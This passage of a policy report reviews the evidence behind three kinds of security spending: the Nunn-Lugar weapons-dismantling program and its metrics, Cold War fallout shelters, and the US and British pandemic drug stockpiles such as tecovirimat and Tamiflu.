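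| Warhead storage sites with better security | n/a | 24 | 24 | 100% |

The 7,616 warheads in the first row were deactivated, meaning they were taken off their missiles or otherwise removed from service. Russia dismantled its own warheads and didn't let American officials watch, so the program can't show how many of the 7,616 no longer exist.

The percentages are also less informative than the counts. In January 2013 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had destroyed 910 intercontinental missiles, 87% of its target. By May it had destroyed 16 more but had met only 72% of its target, because it had raised the target from 1,041 to 1,288.

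The counts are a reliable record of work done because American inspectors could visit Russian bases under arms treaties and see what was left. The Office of Management and Budget relied on similar counts when it rated the program Effective.

The Pentagon's counts are much weaker evidence about theft. The 1991 law aimed both to destroy weapons and to prevent their spread, and the number of missiles destroyed directly measures only the first. Destroying a missile reduces the damage Russia could do in a war but does less to stop terrorists, who would find a few kilograms of uranium much easier to steal than a 200-ton missile in a silo. The rail shipments and storage sites are more relevant to the danger that alarmed Congress, but even there the Pentagon counted trains and fences rather than measuring how much the risk of theft had fallen.

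A tally of sites with security upgrades would include sites where the upgrades weren't used properly. In 2001 GAO reported on a parallel Energy Department program to protect Russian nuclear material. At one site, GAO auditors found the gate to the central storage building open and unattended.

### Would Russia have dismantled the weapons anyway?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in July 1991, months before Nunn and Lugar offered their amendment. The treaty required deep cuts in long-range missiles and bombers, and much of the program's work was helping the successor states make those cuts. So Russia would probably have destroyed many of these weapons without American help. GAO suggested in 1994 that aid would matter less in Russia, which had already begun dismantling missiles, than in Ukraine.

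Aid could still have sped up the work. Suppose Russia would have destroyed all 926 missiles on its own, but five years later. The program would then deserve credit for removing each missile five years early, a total of 4,630 missile-years, but not for any permanent reduction. Removing them sooner might have been valuable, since Russia was poorest and least stable in the 1990s. The scorecard would be the same even if Russia had planned to destroy the missiles on the same dates without aid.

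Russia's later actions are some evidence of what it could do alone. In 2012 it refused to renew the program's original agreement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). A narrower deal in June 2013 ended joint work on missiles, bombers and chemical weapons, and Russia took over the cost. It finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. But by then Russia had benefited from a decade of high oil prices and could use a destruction plant built partly with American money, so this doesn't show that it could have paid for the work in 1993.

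In 1996, the Cato Institute called on Congress to end the program's funding. It argued that the program had done "relatively little" to destroy nuclear weapons and had spent money on side projects such as housing for former Soviet officers. It also argued that the aid eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

Aid freed Russian money only where it paid for dismantling that Russia would otherwise have funded itself. Suppose a dismantling job costs $100 million, and Russia would have done 60% of it at its own expense. If the United States pays for the whole job, it gets $40 million of extra dismantling, and Russia has $60 million to spend on something else. The claim that Russia would have dismantled its weapons anyway and the claim that aid paid for the war in Chechnya therefore both apply only to that $60 million.

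The Pentagon mostly paid American contractors and shipped equipment instead of giving Russia cash. This made the aid somewhat harder to divert to the war in Chechnya, though Russia could still spend on the war whatever it saved by not buying equipment such as missile-cutting machines itself. Cato's two criticisms are also in some tension, because aid that achieved very little can't have relieved Russia of many costs.

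Defenders of the program point first to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. Kazakhstan had already sent its last warheads to Russia when Cato published its critique, and Ukraine and Belarus did the same by the end of 1996. Ukraine is the strongest evidence that the program made a difference, because its government had said it couldn't afford to dismantle its weapons and had made aid one of its conditions for giving them up. But Ukraine also received security assurances and nuclear fuel, so nobody can say how much the program contributed.

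The 9/11 Commission also endorsed Nunn-Lugar in 2004. It called for "a maximum effort" against the spread of these weapons and said the program needed "expansion, improvement and resources", according to a statement from Lugar's office reproduced by the Acronym Institute. This is again expert judgment about the hazard, and it adds no evidence about the program's results.

### The rocket-fuel plant

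The program's most embarrassing failure was a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Dismantling liquid-fueled missiles leaves large amounts of heptyl, a highly toxic fuel, and the Pentagon agreed to build a plant to turn it into commercial chemicals. In early 2002, with the plant nearly finished, Russian officials revealed that they had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites.

The plant had cost about $95 million and never processed any fuel. The Pentagon's inspector general found that program managers had relied on Russian assurances without getting a binding commitment to supply the fuel. The Pentagon also spent almost $100 million on a plant at Votkinsk to dispose of solid-fuel rocket motors, but dropped the project in 2003 after local authorities refused to provide the land.

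The planners of the Krasnoyarsk plant needed to find out whether Russia had another use for the fuel. Investigating this counterfactual would have cost fairly little. They could have asked for regular access to the storage tanks, or made construction payments depend on fuel deliveries. A component test wouldn't have helped, because the plant may well have worked as designed.

The program's defenders can fairly reply that these were two projects among many and that managers corrected the problem. The Pentagon began holding regular reviews with Russian officials and writing Russia's obligations into project plans. GAO reported in 2005 that management had improved, but that the Pentagon still had no process for evaluating completed projects, more than 13 years into the program. The difficulty of measuring averted attacks does not easily explain that gap, since an evaluator can at least check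 whether a finished plant has anything to process.

### The 2012 review of the program's metrics

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop metrics for the program's "impact and effectiveness" and then have the National Academy of Sciences review them. By that time the program was moving from destroying weapons to training border guards and improving disease laboratories, often outside the former Soviet Union. According to the academy, some critics doubted that a laboratory in Africa was the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon replied that many people could already make biological weapons, so it was important to know the scientists and their intentions.

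The Pentagon delivered its metrics in September 2010. The academy's committee judged them reasonable for projects that eliminate weapons or gather them in fewer places, and a "reasonable starting point" for the newer work. For instance, it accepted tons of nerve agent destroyed as a measure for a plant that destroys chemical weapons. But it asked why the Pentagon didn't also track worker safety and emissions, since the stated goal was to destroy the weapons safely.

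The National Academy of Sciences mainly complained that the Pentagon hadn't explained how its activities made Americans safer. One reported success was that Ukrainian border guards had caught a shipment of smuggled frozen chicken legs. The Academy thought a strong case could be made for counting this, presumably because guards who catch smuggled food might also catch smuggled uranium, but the Pentagon had to make that case and hadn't.

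The committee also said that no set of metrics can make up for a bad strategy, show why a number is falling or identify the best remedy. Most importantly, metrics "cannot measure something that does not happen". The National Academy of Sciences concluded that the Pentagon could never show that any particular thing it had done had prevented attacks. It could only use indirect measures, chosen according to a theory of what makes an attack more likely. If that theory is wrong, the program can meet all its targets without reducing the danger.

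It recommended that the Pentagon state each program's objective and how it reduces a threat, agree with the partner country on metrics and a baseline at the start, use exercises where appropriate, and have someone independent evaluate the results. It also recommended measuring both the training border guards receive and changes in what they catch.

To test whether border guards can stop uranium from leaving a country by road, an evaluator could send harmless radioactive samples through the border in unmarked trucks before the guards are trained, then repeat the test a year later. If the guards find 3 of 20 samples the first time and 14 of 20 the second, they have clearly improved. The number of real seizures is harder to interpret, because it can rise when smuggling increases as well as when guards improve.

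The National Academy of Sciences committee briefly considered randomized trials and rejected them. It argued in a footnote that CTR has too few projects for meaningful control groups, and that its budgets, aims and political conditions change too often for a fixed protocol. This argument is convincing for missile destruction, where a control group would require leaving some missiles intact.

The case for funding without trial evidence is less convincing for the parts of the program that involve many people or places. A country that plans to train guards at 60 border posts could randomly choose 30 to train first, then send test shipments through all 60 before training the rest. Comparing the results would separate the effect of the training from the effect of other changes, such as a new border chief.

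A trial could also have tested the jobs program for weapons scientists. The United States and its partners gave civilian work to more than 22,000 of these scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills. The National Academy of Sciences cites a 2004 survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, in which about 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Western aid made them significantly less likely to consider it, according to the survey.

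This comparison of scientists who received aid with others who didn't is closer to outcome evidence than anything on the scorecard. But scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been less interested in working in North Korea, and those with something to hide may have lied. The committee warned about both biases. If more qualified scientists applied than the grant programs could support, choosing among them by lottery would have prevented the first bias.

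The biological work is harder still to evaluate. By May 2013 the program had secured 47 of a planned 82 laboratories, but a secure laboratory may have been in little danger of theft to begin with. The committee advised the Pentagon to look beyond such counts and ask whether it was building trust with foreign scientists. It also suggested checking whether scientists contact colleagues abroad when a dangerous infection appears, which is a more useful test because trust is easy to claim.

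### The radiation monitors that failed their tests

Some nuclear security measures are easier to test. After 2001 the United States installed radiation monitors at its ports and border crossings, and trucks drove between them. The monitors could detect radiation but not identify its source, so officers had to spend time on a lot of harmless cargo, because ceramics, cat litter and bananas are all slightly radioactive.

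In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security announced contracts worth about $1.2 billion for a new kind of radiation monitor, the advanced spectroscopic portal. It was designed to distinguish weapons material from harmless radioactive goods, such as cat litter, by the energies of their radiation, and would cost more than twice as much as the existing monitors. The department supported the purchase with a cost-benefit analysis that assumed the new monitors would identify highly enriched uranium 95% of the time.

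GAO compared this assumption with the department's own tests from the previous year. The three prototypes had identified unshielded uranium only 70 to 88% of the time, and only 17 to 53% of the time when testers masked it with a harmless radioactive material. Congress then barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the new monitors were significantly more effective than the old ones.

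GAO found in 2007 that before the next tests, the department had let the manufacturers do practice runs with many of the same materials and adjust their monitors. Monitors adjusted this way may do worse with materials that weren't in the practice runs.

The department ran better tests in 2008. GAO's review found that the new monitors outperformed the old ones when uranium was lightly shielded, but the advantage mostly disappeared with slightly more or less shielding. In trials at working ports in 2009, the monitors raised too many false alarms, and one shut down without alerting the officer using it. The department canceled the program in 2011, after spending more than $200 million.

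These tests showed that the monitors weren't worth their price, though they couldn't show whether the monitors would prevent a nuclear attack. The department had no good reason to sign the contracts before testing, because the comparison required only some uranium, some shielding and both kinds of monitor.

### Funding and scope in 2026

American cooperation with Russia mostly stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and CTR now works mainly in other countries. It covers dangerous pathogens, chemical security, nuclear security, border controls and the elimination of weapons. Congress provided $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked for $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22%. Its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* attributes the cut to new defense priorities and a wish for allies to bear more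 of the burden, and doesn't cite any evaluation of the program.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the requested amount, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the administration also intends to leave an international center in Kyiv, founded in 1993, that trains scientists to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

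The Pentagon now has a budget for independent evaluations of its work with foreign partners. In 2026 it was $1.1 million, out of $5.2 billion for all such work, including CTR, or about 2 cents of every $100. Another $8.1 million went to routine assessment and monitoring. The Pentagon wants to raise the evaluation budget to $2.6 million in 2027.

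## What evidence supported Cold War fallout shelters?

Unlike Nunn-Lugar, which was meant to make a nuclear explosion less likely, civil defense was meant to keep people alive if a nuclear war happened. In the United States, it relied for years on fallout shelters. Engineers could measure quite accurately how much radiation a shelter would stop, but they couldn't show how many people a national shelter program would save, and officials argued about that for three decades.

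### How a fallout shelter works

A nuclear weapon that explodes at ground level sucks up soil, makes it radioactive and scatters it downwind as *fallout*, in grains like sand or salt. The grains give off gamma rays, which pass through walls and damage the body's cells.

Fallout loses its strength quickly. The Department of Defense (1963) told Congress that the radiation falls to roughly 10% in 7 hours and 1% in two days. The usual approximation is

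$$R(t)=R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

where $R_1$ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and $t$ is the time in hours. The total exposure between hour $a$ and hour $b$ is then

$$D=5R_1\left(a^{-0.2}-b^{-0.2}\right)$$

Suppose fallout reaches a town one hour after the explosion, and a person who stayed outdoors for the first two weeks would receive 3,000 roentgens, a unit of gamma exposure. Without medical care, about 450 roentgens in a short time would kill roughly half the people exposed. By this formula, the person would receive about 2,050 of the 3,000 roentgens in the first day.

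A shelter's *protection factor* is the outdoor dose divided by the indoor dose. With a factor of 40, an outdoor dose of 3,000 roentgens becomes 75 indoors, which is too little to make most people ill. Protection comes from the mass of the material between people and the fallout. Eighteen inches of earth or 12 inches of concrete cut gamma radiation to a tenth, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A factor of 40 therefore takes about 29 inches of earth. An ordinary basement has a factor of about 10, so a family there would receive 300 roentgens, which could kill some of them. Piling 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls would lower that to about 30.

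These figures apply only to people who get inside in time. Anyone who spent the first hour of fallout outdoors in this town would already have received about 565 roentgens.

Researchers tested fallout shelters without waiting for a nuclear attack. In one experiment for the Atomic Energy Commission, they simulated fallout by pumping a sealed capsule of radioactive cobalt through a long tube spread over the ground, then measured the radiation inside the shelter. The protection factor at its center was about 5,000, meaning that a person there would receive about 1/5,000 of the dose they would receive in the open. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later gave ordinary families tools and instructions and found that they could build an adequate shelter in 24 to 36 hours. These tests provided strong evidence on two separate components, shielding and construction, though digging would be much harder in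 frozen or muddy ground.

### From the Gaither report to the shelter survey

In November 1957 the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, gave President Eisenhower *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's chairman. It recommended fallout shelters for the whole country. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defense, defending the idea in 1958. Shelters would cost $22.5 billion, when the country spent $40 billion a year on its military. Hoegh argued that they would also help deter an attack, because an enemy who knew Americans could survive would expect them to retaliate.

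Eisenhower preferred to pay for research and encourage families to build their own shelters. President Kennedy went further in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when he asked Congress for another $207.6 million for civil defense at once. Congress granted all of it. The government had spent only $619 million on civil defense in the previous decade, or 34 cents per person a year, according to Time's *All Out Against Fallout*.

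This was unusual. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, lists the amounts requested and granted for each year. (The Federal Emergency Management Agency, or FEMA, commissioned this history, which is openly sympathetic to civil defense.) Some of the figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 |
| 1959 | 74.1 | 43.0 |
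| 1962 (Kennedy's extra request) | 207.6 | 207.6 |
| 1963 (before a $15 million supplement) | 695.0 | 113.0 |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 111.6 |
| 1965 | 358.0 | 105.2 |

The Kennedy administration funded a national survey of existing places that could serve as shelters. By November 1963 the surveyors had found room for 104 million people in more than 125,000 buildings, caves, mines and tunnels. About 70% of the space was above ground, in the inner parts of tall buildings.

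The total of 104 million spaces measures the program's output, and it overstates how many were ready for use. Owners had licensed space for only about 54 million people, and officials had fully or partly stocked enough for 26 million. Each stocked space had 14 quarts of water and 10,000 calories of food, or about 700 calories a day for two weeks. More than half of the 104 million spaces were in the 24 largest metropolitan areas, where many people would die in the blast before any fallout arrived.

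### The prediction of tens of millions of lives

The Department of Defense simulated many different attacks to estimate how many people shelters would save. Its forecasts assumed 240 million shelter spaces for a future population of 210 million, so that people would have a space both at work and at home. Shelters raised the number of survivors from 60 million to 110 million in the middle of the range of simulated attacks, and from 30 million to 100 million in the heaviest attacks.

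Fallout shelters would mostly have helped people far enough from the explosions to survive the blast. In one simulated attack on cities, industry and military bases, 41% of the population suffered no blast damage, and another 20% were in areas where 95% would survive the blast, but 85% of the population faced lethal or dangerous radiation. Combining the department's survival rates for each zone suggests that about 71% of Americans, or 150 million people, would have survived the blast. Without shelter, many of them would then have died from fallout radiation that a few feet of earth could block. This was the supporters' best argument, and no critic had a good rebuttal to the physics behind it.

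Fallout shelters were also cheap, because the survey had found so much existing space. The Department of Defense put the federal cost of the whole fallout system at $2.35 billion, or $48 for each life saved. Adding blast shelters in 100 cities would have brought the total to $18.75 billion. The department's figures imply that the extra money would have saved about 25 million more people, at roughly $670 each.

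All these prices apply only if the war happens. The fallout system would cost about $25 billion in today's money and save about 49 million people in an attack. Valuing each life saved at $10 million, the system would break even if the chance of such an attack during the shelters' lifetime was about 1 in 20,000. If the shelters saved only a tenth as many people, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Few people would have put the chance that low in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

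The estimate of lives saved depended on several guesses. The department assumed that 10% of people would fail to use a shelter and that many others would arrive late or leave too soon, but it had no data from a nuclear attack on a country with shelters to test these assumptions. It left out deaths from fires that spread beyond the blast area because it lacked the data. It also left out the protection that shelters and other buildings would give against blast, and assumed that the two omissions offset each other.

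### The 1963 hearings

Kennedy next proposed that the federal government help pay for shelters in schools, hospitals and other nonprofit buildings. He asked for $460 million for fiscal year 1963, and Congress refused because no law authorized the spending. By then the Berlin crisis had eased. "When the skies are clear," Kennedy remarked, "no one is interested," as Time reported in 1962.

In May 1963 Representative F. Edward Hébert opened hearings on a bill to authorize the payments, openly intending to defeat it. His committee's lawyer listed nearly every known criticism. Fallout shelters wouldn't stop blast or fire. Survivors might come out to a country without doctors, electricity or usable farmland. Children spend most of their time outside school, so a school shelter might be empty or in the wrong place. The Soviet Union might take a large shelter program as a sign that the United States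 planned to strike first.

Steuart Pittman, who ran civil defense at the Pentagon, answered these points one by one. He told the committee that shelters could save 25 million to 65 million people, and that far fewer people would die later from contamination or shortages than in the first days. After hearing 108 witnesses, Hébert and his colleagues changed their minds, and in September the House passed the bill by about two to one.

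The Senate never voted on the shelter bill. Senator Henry Jackson shelved it in 1964 because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had linked shelters to a decision on missile defense, and the White House gave no sign that it wanted the bill passed. Pittman resigned. From 1951 to 1980, Congress gave civil defense about $2.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation, only slightly more than the 1963 estimate for the fallout system alone.

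A National Academy of Sciences study, published in 1964, concluded that gaps in technical knowledge were not holding civil defense back. Its members mostly thought the Pentagon's program gave close to the best protection possible for the money. But they also considered it the minimum, and thought a smaller national effort might not be worth making.

### Would shelters change the war?

The break-even calculation assumes that shelters affect neither the chance nor the size of an attack. Critics doubted both assumptions because the Soviet Union, unlike an asteroid, could react to preparations against it.

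An adversary that wanted to be able to kill a certain number of Americans could offset shelters by adding warheads. The Department of Defense made a similar argument against missile defense. If the United States defended some cities, the Soviets could target others, or set off ground explosions upwind of a defended city and kill its people with fallout.

In the department's own simulations, moving from the middle of the range of attacks to the heavy end reduced the number of survivors by only 10 million with shelters, compared with 30 million without them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that deliberately targeting people could kill another 20 million to 30 million on each side. Together, a larger attack and the targeting of people would have canceled most, though not clearly all, of the 50 million lives saved. This estimate is rough because it adds figures from different studies.

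Estimates for the Soviet Union varied much more. A Boeing study calculated that if the Soviets evacuated their cities as planned and the evacuees dug hasty shelters, an American attack would kill 2% of the population, or about 5 million people. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that even after a fully successful evacuation, the United States could kill 70 million to 85 million people by aiming its reserve weapons at the evacuees. The agency also assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection from fallout. Field exercises could have tested that assumption, but not whether an American president would order an attack on evacuees.

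Critics also feared that shelters would make leaders more willing to risk war by making it seem survivable. Hoegh, too, thought that shelters would make an American nuclear strike more believable. He expected this to deter the Soviets, while critics expected it to make American leaders reckless or Soviet leaders panic.

Shelters would have had to raise the risk of war substantially to outweigh the lives they saved. In the middle of the Department of Defense's range, an attack kills 150 million people without shelters and 100 million with them. If shelters raised the yearly chance of war from 1% to 1.5%, expected deaths would be 1.5 million a year with or without them. An increase that big seems unlikely for a modest program that mostly marked existing buildings with signs and stocked them with crackers. It seems more plausible for a crash program to build blast shelters during a crisis.

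### Evacuation and the 1979 assessment

In the mid-1970s American planners turned to *crisis relocation*, which meant moving people out of likely target areas during the days before an expected attack. Evacuation plans cost much less in peacetime than blast shelters. The Office of Technology Assessment collected official estimates of how many Americans would die within 30 days of a very large Soviet attack, in millions:

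| Estimate by | No civil defense | People use existing shelters | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 1977 | 155 to 165 | 110 to 145 | 40 to 55 |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, 1978 | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1978 | 105 to 131 | 76 to 85 | n/a |

The two evacuation estimates differ by a factor of two or more mainly because the analysts assumed different amounts of fallout protection for the evacuees. Both depend on several days of warning, which a surprise attack would not provide. Even with a long warning, a president might hesitate to order an evacuation, since emptying the cities could convince the Soviets that an American attack was coming. No one could tell evacuees in advance which areas would be safe, because that would depend on the wind.

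Deaths from smaller attacks were just as hard to predict. For a Soviet strike on American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, the Office of Technology Assessment found estimates ranging from 2 million to 22 million deaths. The high estimate was based on a protection factor of 3, about what people have in daily life, and the low one on everyone moving to shelters with a factor of at least 25. Seasonal changes in wind alone could alter casualties by a factor of about three. Congress had reason to be careful with such numbers. Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* reports that in 1975 the same office had found unreasonable assumptions behind some surprisingly low Pentagon casualty estimates.

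The 1979 assessment also contradicted Pittman on what would happen after people left the shelters. Survivors would have to restart production of food, fuel and medicine before their stocks ran out. If they failed, the later deaths and damage could be as bad as those from the explosions. The office had no way to predict whether they would succeed.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense." The food in the shelters had passed its shelf life, and the plan was to restock them during a crisis. Bardyl Tirana, who had just run the program, estimated that 30 years of civil defense might add 6 million to 8 million survivors in a large war. But the office deliberately did not say whether a bigger program would make much difference or be worth the money.

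### Reagan's plan

In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending about $4.2 billion over seven years, mostly on crisis relocation. This proposal became harder to defend when T. K. Jones, who had written the optimistic Boeing study and was by then a Pentagon official, told a reporter that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, and that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels.

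Jones was roughly right that earth shields people from fallout, as the Oak Ridge tests had shown. But his remark left out every other assumption behind the estimates, and it made the program sound absurd. Many cities and counties refused to take part in evacuation planning. For 1983 the administration asked Congress for about $250 million and got roughly $150 million, and by the middle of the decade FEMA had given up on plans to relocate city residents.

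The earlier models also did not account for smoke from burning cities. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that this smoke could block sunlight and cool much of the world, a possibility they called nuclear winter. Researchers still dispute how severe the cooling would be, but a serious loss of harvests would kill many of the people shelters had saved from fallout.

### What tests could have settled

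Tests could have narrowed several of these disagreements at a modest cost. The Pentagon could have picked 50 towns, given shelter maps and regular drills to a random half, and then sounded the sirens without notice in all 50. It could then have counted the people who reached a marked shelter within an hour, which would have replaced the guess that 90% of the population would use one. Volunteers could have lived on the stocked food and water for two weeks in midsummer. Officials could also have tried evacuating a medium-sized city, since the United States had never attempted a large evacuation, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

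Fire was a harder problem, but records from the bombing of German and Japanese cities were a better starting point than assuming that some other factor canceled it out. Economists could identify some of the factories that recovery would depend on, but they could not predict whether survivors would cooperate. Whether shelters made war more likely depended on the private judgments of a few Soviet and American leaders. A funder in 1963 could reasonably have supported the cheap fallout program without settling that question, while demanding drills before paying for anything much larger.

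### Switzerland, Finland and the new European shelters

Switzerland now has about 9 million shelter places, roughly one for each resident. Its laws have required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s, and exempt owners pay a fee instead. Finland requires shelters in large new buildings and has places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Finnish owners often use their shelters as storerooms or sports halls, but must be able to clear them within 72 hours.

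The main objections to American shelters are much weaker in these countries. Neither has nuclear weapons, so no one could mistake its shelters for preparation for a first strike. Much of the fallout danger to Switzerland would come from explosions in other countries, and an attacker would have little reason to add warheads to overcome Swiss shelters. The shelters can also protect people from conventional bombs.

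Other European governments have renewed their interest in shelters since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, mainly because of the threat of conventional attack. In January 2025 Norway's government proposed restoring a requirement for shelters in large new buildings, which the country had dropped in 1998. A Polish law that took effect the same month commits the government to spend at least 0.3% of national income each year on civil protection, including shelters. In 2025 Germany had public shelter for fewer than 500,000 of its roughly 84 million people, and the head of its civil protection agency called for a million places in adapted tunnels, metro stations and basements.

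Researchers could collect outcome evidence on shelters in Ukraine, because missiles and drones hit cities there often enough to compare people who reached a shelter with people who didn't. The comparison would have to account for location, since people who live near shelters in metro stations may also live closer to the targets.

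## What evidence do governments require for pandemic stockpiles?

Regulators normally approve a drug only after trials show that it helps patients. Governments have bought drugs and vaccines for emergencies on weaker evidence, and how much evidence they required has varied a lot between products. The United States stockpiled a smallpox drug because it kept infected monkeys alive, and Britain enlarged its stock of a flu drug after advisers guessed that it would roughly halve deaths. Researchers later tested both drugs on sick people, and neither worked as well as hoped.

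### How the United States decides what to store

The Strategic National Stockpile began in 1999 as a reserve of medicines for responding to terrorist attacks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress also wanted products that nobody was selling, such as a treatment for smallpox, which had disappeared in the 1970s. Companies had little reason to develop one because the government would be their only large customer.

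The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set money aside so that companies could count on a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* puts the original fund at $5.593 billion for ten years. By 2011 Congress had canceled or moved $1.461 billion of it, partly to pay for pandemic flu preparations and basic research.

Project BioShield funds products against agents, such as anthrax, that the Department of Homeland Security has judged a "material threat" to the country. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees BioShield through its branch ASPR, then assesses how many people might need treatment and whether existing products would be enough. HHS can buy a product before the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but only if the data so far make approval likely within a fixed period, originally eight years. The 2004 Act also required the president to approve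 each purchase, but Congress removed that step in 2016. The company gets most of its money on delivery.

This process focuses more on how bad a plausible attack would be than on how likely one is. Its results also change with events. Kadlec writes in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that the perceived risk of such attacks has changed significantly over the past two decades.

BioShield's first big contract, in 2004, promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine proved unstable, and HHS canceled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen failed to start a clinical trial on time. Because the government was to pay on delivery, it lost little of the money, but the effort had taken two years. Ten years after the Act passed, the government still had no countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most dangerous, according to the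 Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014).

The stockpile's worst failure was its shortage of N95 respirators in 2020, which had little to do with trials. It sent out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million usable ones, but officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade nearly half of the stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine, whose maker lobbied hard for the contracts. Nobody had shown that respirators were less useful than the vaccine. In fiscal year 2024 Congress provided about $980 million for the stockpile and $825 million for BioShield.

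### Approval from animal data

Nobody can run an ordinary trial of a smallpox treatment, because there are no patients and infecting volunteers would be unethical. FDA wrote a special route for such products in May 2002, the Animal Rule. FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* emphasizes that it applies only in limited circumstances. A company using it has to do the following:

1. Show that human trials of effectiveness would be unethical or infeasible. If FDA could approve the product in the usual way, the company can't use the rule.
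2. Explain how the disease or poison does its damage and how the product prevents it.
3. Run well-controlled studies in animals whose response should predict the human one, normally in more than one species. The outcome has to be something that matters to people, usually survival.
4. Measure how much of the drug reaches the animals' blood at a dose that works, and find a human dose that should work equally well.
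5. Test the product's safety in people.
6. After approval, study the product in patients if an outbreak makes that possible.

Tecovirimat, sold as Tpoxx, went through this process. The smallpox virus barely infects most animals, so researchers gave monkeys a lethal dose of a related virus, mpox (formerly monkeypox), and gave rabbits another relative, rabbitpox. At adequate doses, more than 90% of the treated animals survived, while most of the untreated ones died. The company then gave the drug to 359 healthy volunteers and found no serious safety problem. At the dose it chose, people had more of the drug in their blood than the monkeys had needed.

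In 2011, HHS signed a contract worth about $433 million for tecovirimat, a smallpox drug. The FDA did not approve the drug until July 2018.

The animal studies were randomized and found a very large effect, so there is little doubt that tecovirimat protects monkeys. It is less certain that the drug protects people. Drugs that work in animals often fail in people, which is why regulators normally require human trials.

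### Tecovirimat against mpox

Mpox began spreading around the world in 2022, and researchers could finally give tecovirimat to people infected with the same virus that the monkeys had received.

The first large trial, PALM007, took place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where clade I, the more dangerous type of mpox virus, was circulating. Researchers randomly assigned 597 hospitalized adults and children to receive either tecovirimat or a placebo for 14 days. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that the drug didn't make their lesions heal faster. Across both groups, 1.7% of patients died, compared with 4.6% of reported cases in the country in 2023. Good hospital care, which both groups received, may explain some of that gap, so the gap isn't evidence that the drug prevents deaths.

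The second trial, STOMP, tested tecovirimat against the milder clade II at 49 sites in seven countries. It assigned 275 adults to the drug and 137 to a placebo. After 29 days, 83% of the tecovirimat group and 84% of the placebo group had recovered, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn't improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. The drug also didn't reduce severe pain or clear the virus sooner. Joseph Eron, one of the investigators, said scientists had widely expected the drug to work.

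These results don't prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. The monkeys started treatment a few days after infection and would otherwise have died. Most people with mpox recover without the drug, and those who take it start after symptoms appear, when the immune system may already be clearing the virus. About ten people died in PALM007, far too few to tell whether the drug prevents deaths. In a smallpox outbreak, doctors could also treat people soon after exposure, before they felt ill.

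But the trials should still reduce confidence in the drug. Suppose officials were 70% sure that it would save smallpox patients. If a drug that works against smallpox had a 40% chance of showing no benefit in these trials, and a useless drug had a 95% chance, officials should now be about 50% sure. (The numbers are made up, and someone who thinks mpox is a poor guide to smallpox would lower their confidence less.)

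Storing tecovirimat may be worthwhile even if it has only a 50% chance of working. Smallpox killed about 30% of unvaccinated patients. If the drug would prevent a third of those deaths when it works, treating one patient cuts the expected risk of death by 5 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that is worth $500,000. The 2011 contract would then break even if the drug it bought treated about 870 smallpox patients on average, which is equivalent to a 1% chance of an outbreak with 87,000 patients. Judging how likely such an outbreak is requires evidence about the hazard, which the mpox trials didn't change.

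### Britain's Tamiflu stockpile

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) blocks an enzyme that flu viruses need to spread. Its maker, Roche, tested it in people with ordinary winter flu, and European regulators approved it in 2002. Most reviewers agreed that it shortened the illness. The trials provided much less evidence on whether it prevented serious illness, the outcome that matters in a pandemic, because few participants became seriously ill.

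In 2005, when bird flu was killing people in Asia, the British government decided to buy enough Tamiflu for a quarter of the population. The Department of Health considered the threat so urgent that it wrote no business case, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). By 2013 the department had spent £424 million on Tamiflu and another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug, in case a flu strain became resistant to Tamiflu.

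The same drug had to meet a stricter standard for everyday use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assessed whether it was worth the cost for treating winter flu, and recommended it for people at higher risk. The health service's doctors and hospitals spent only £2.7 million on it from 2002 to 2013.

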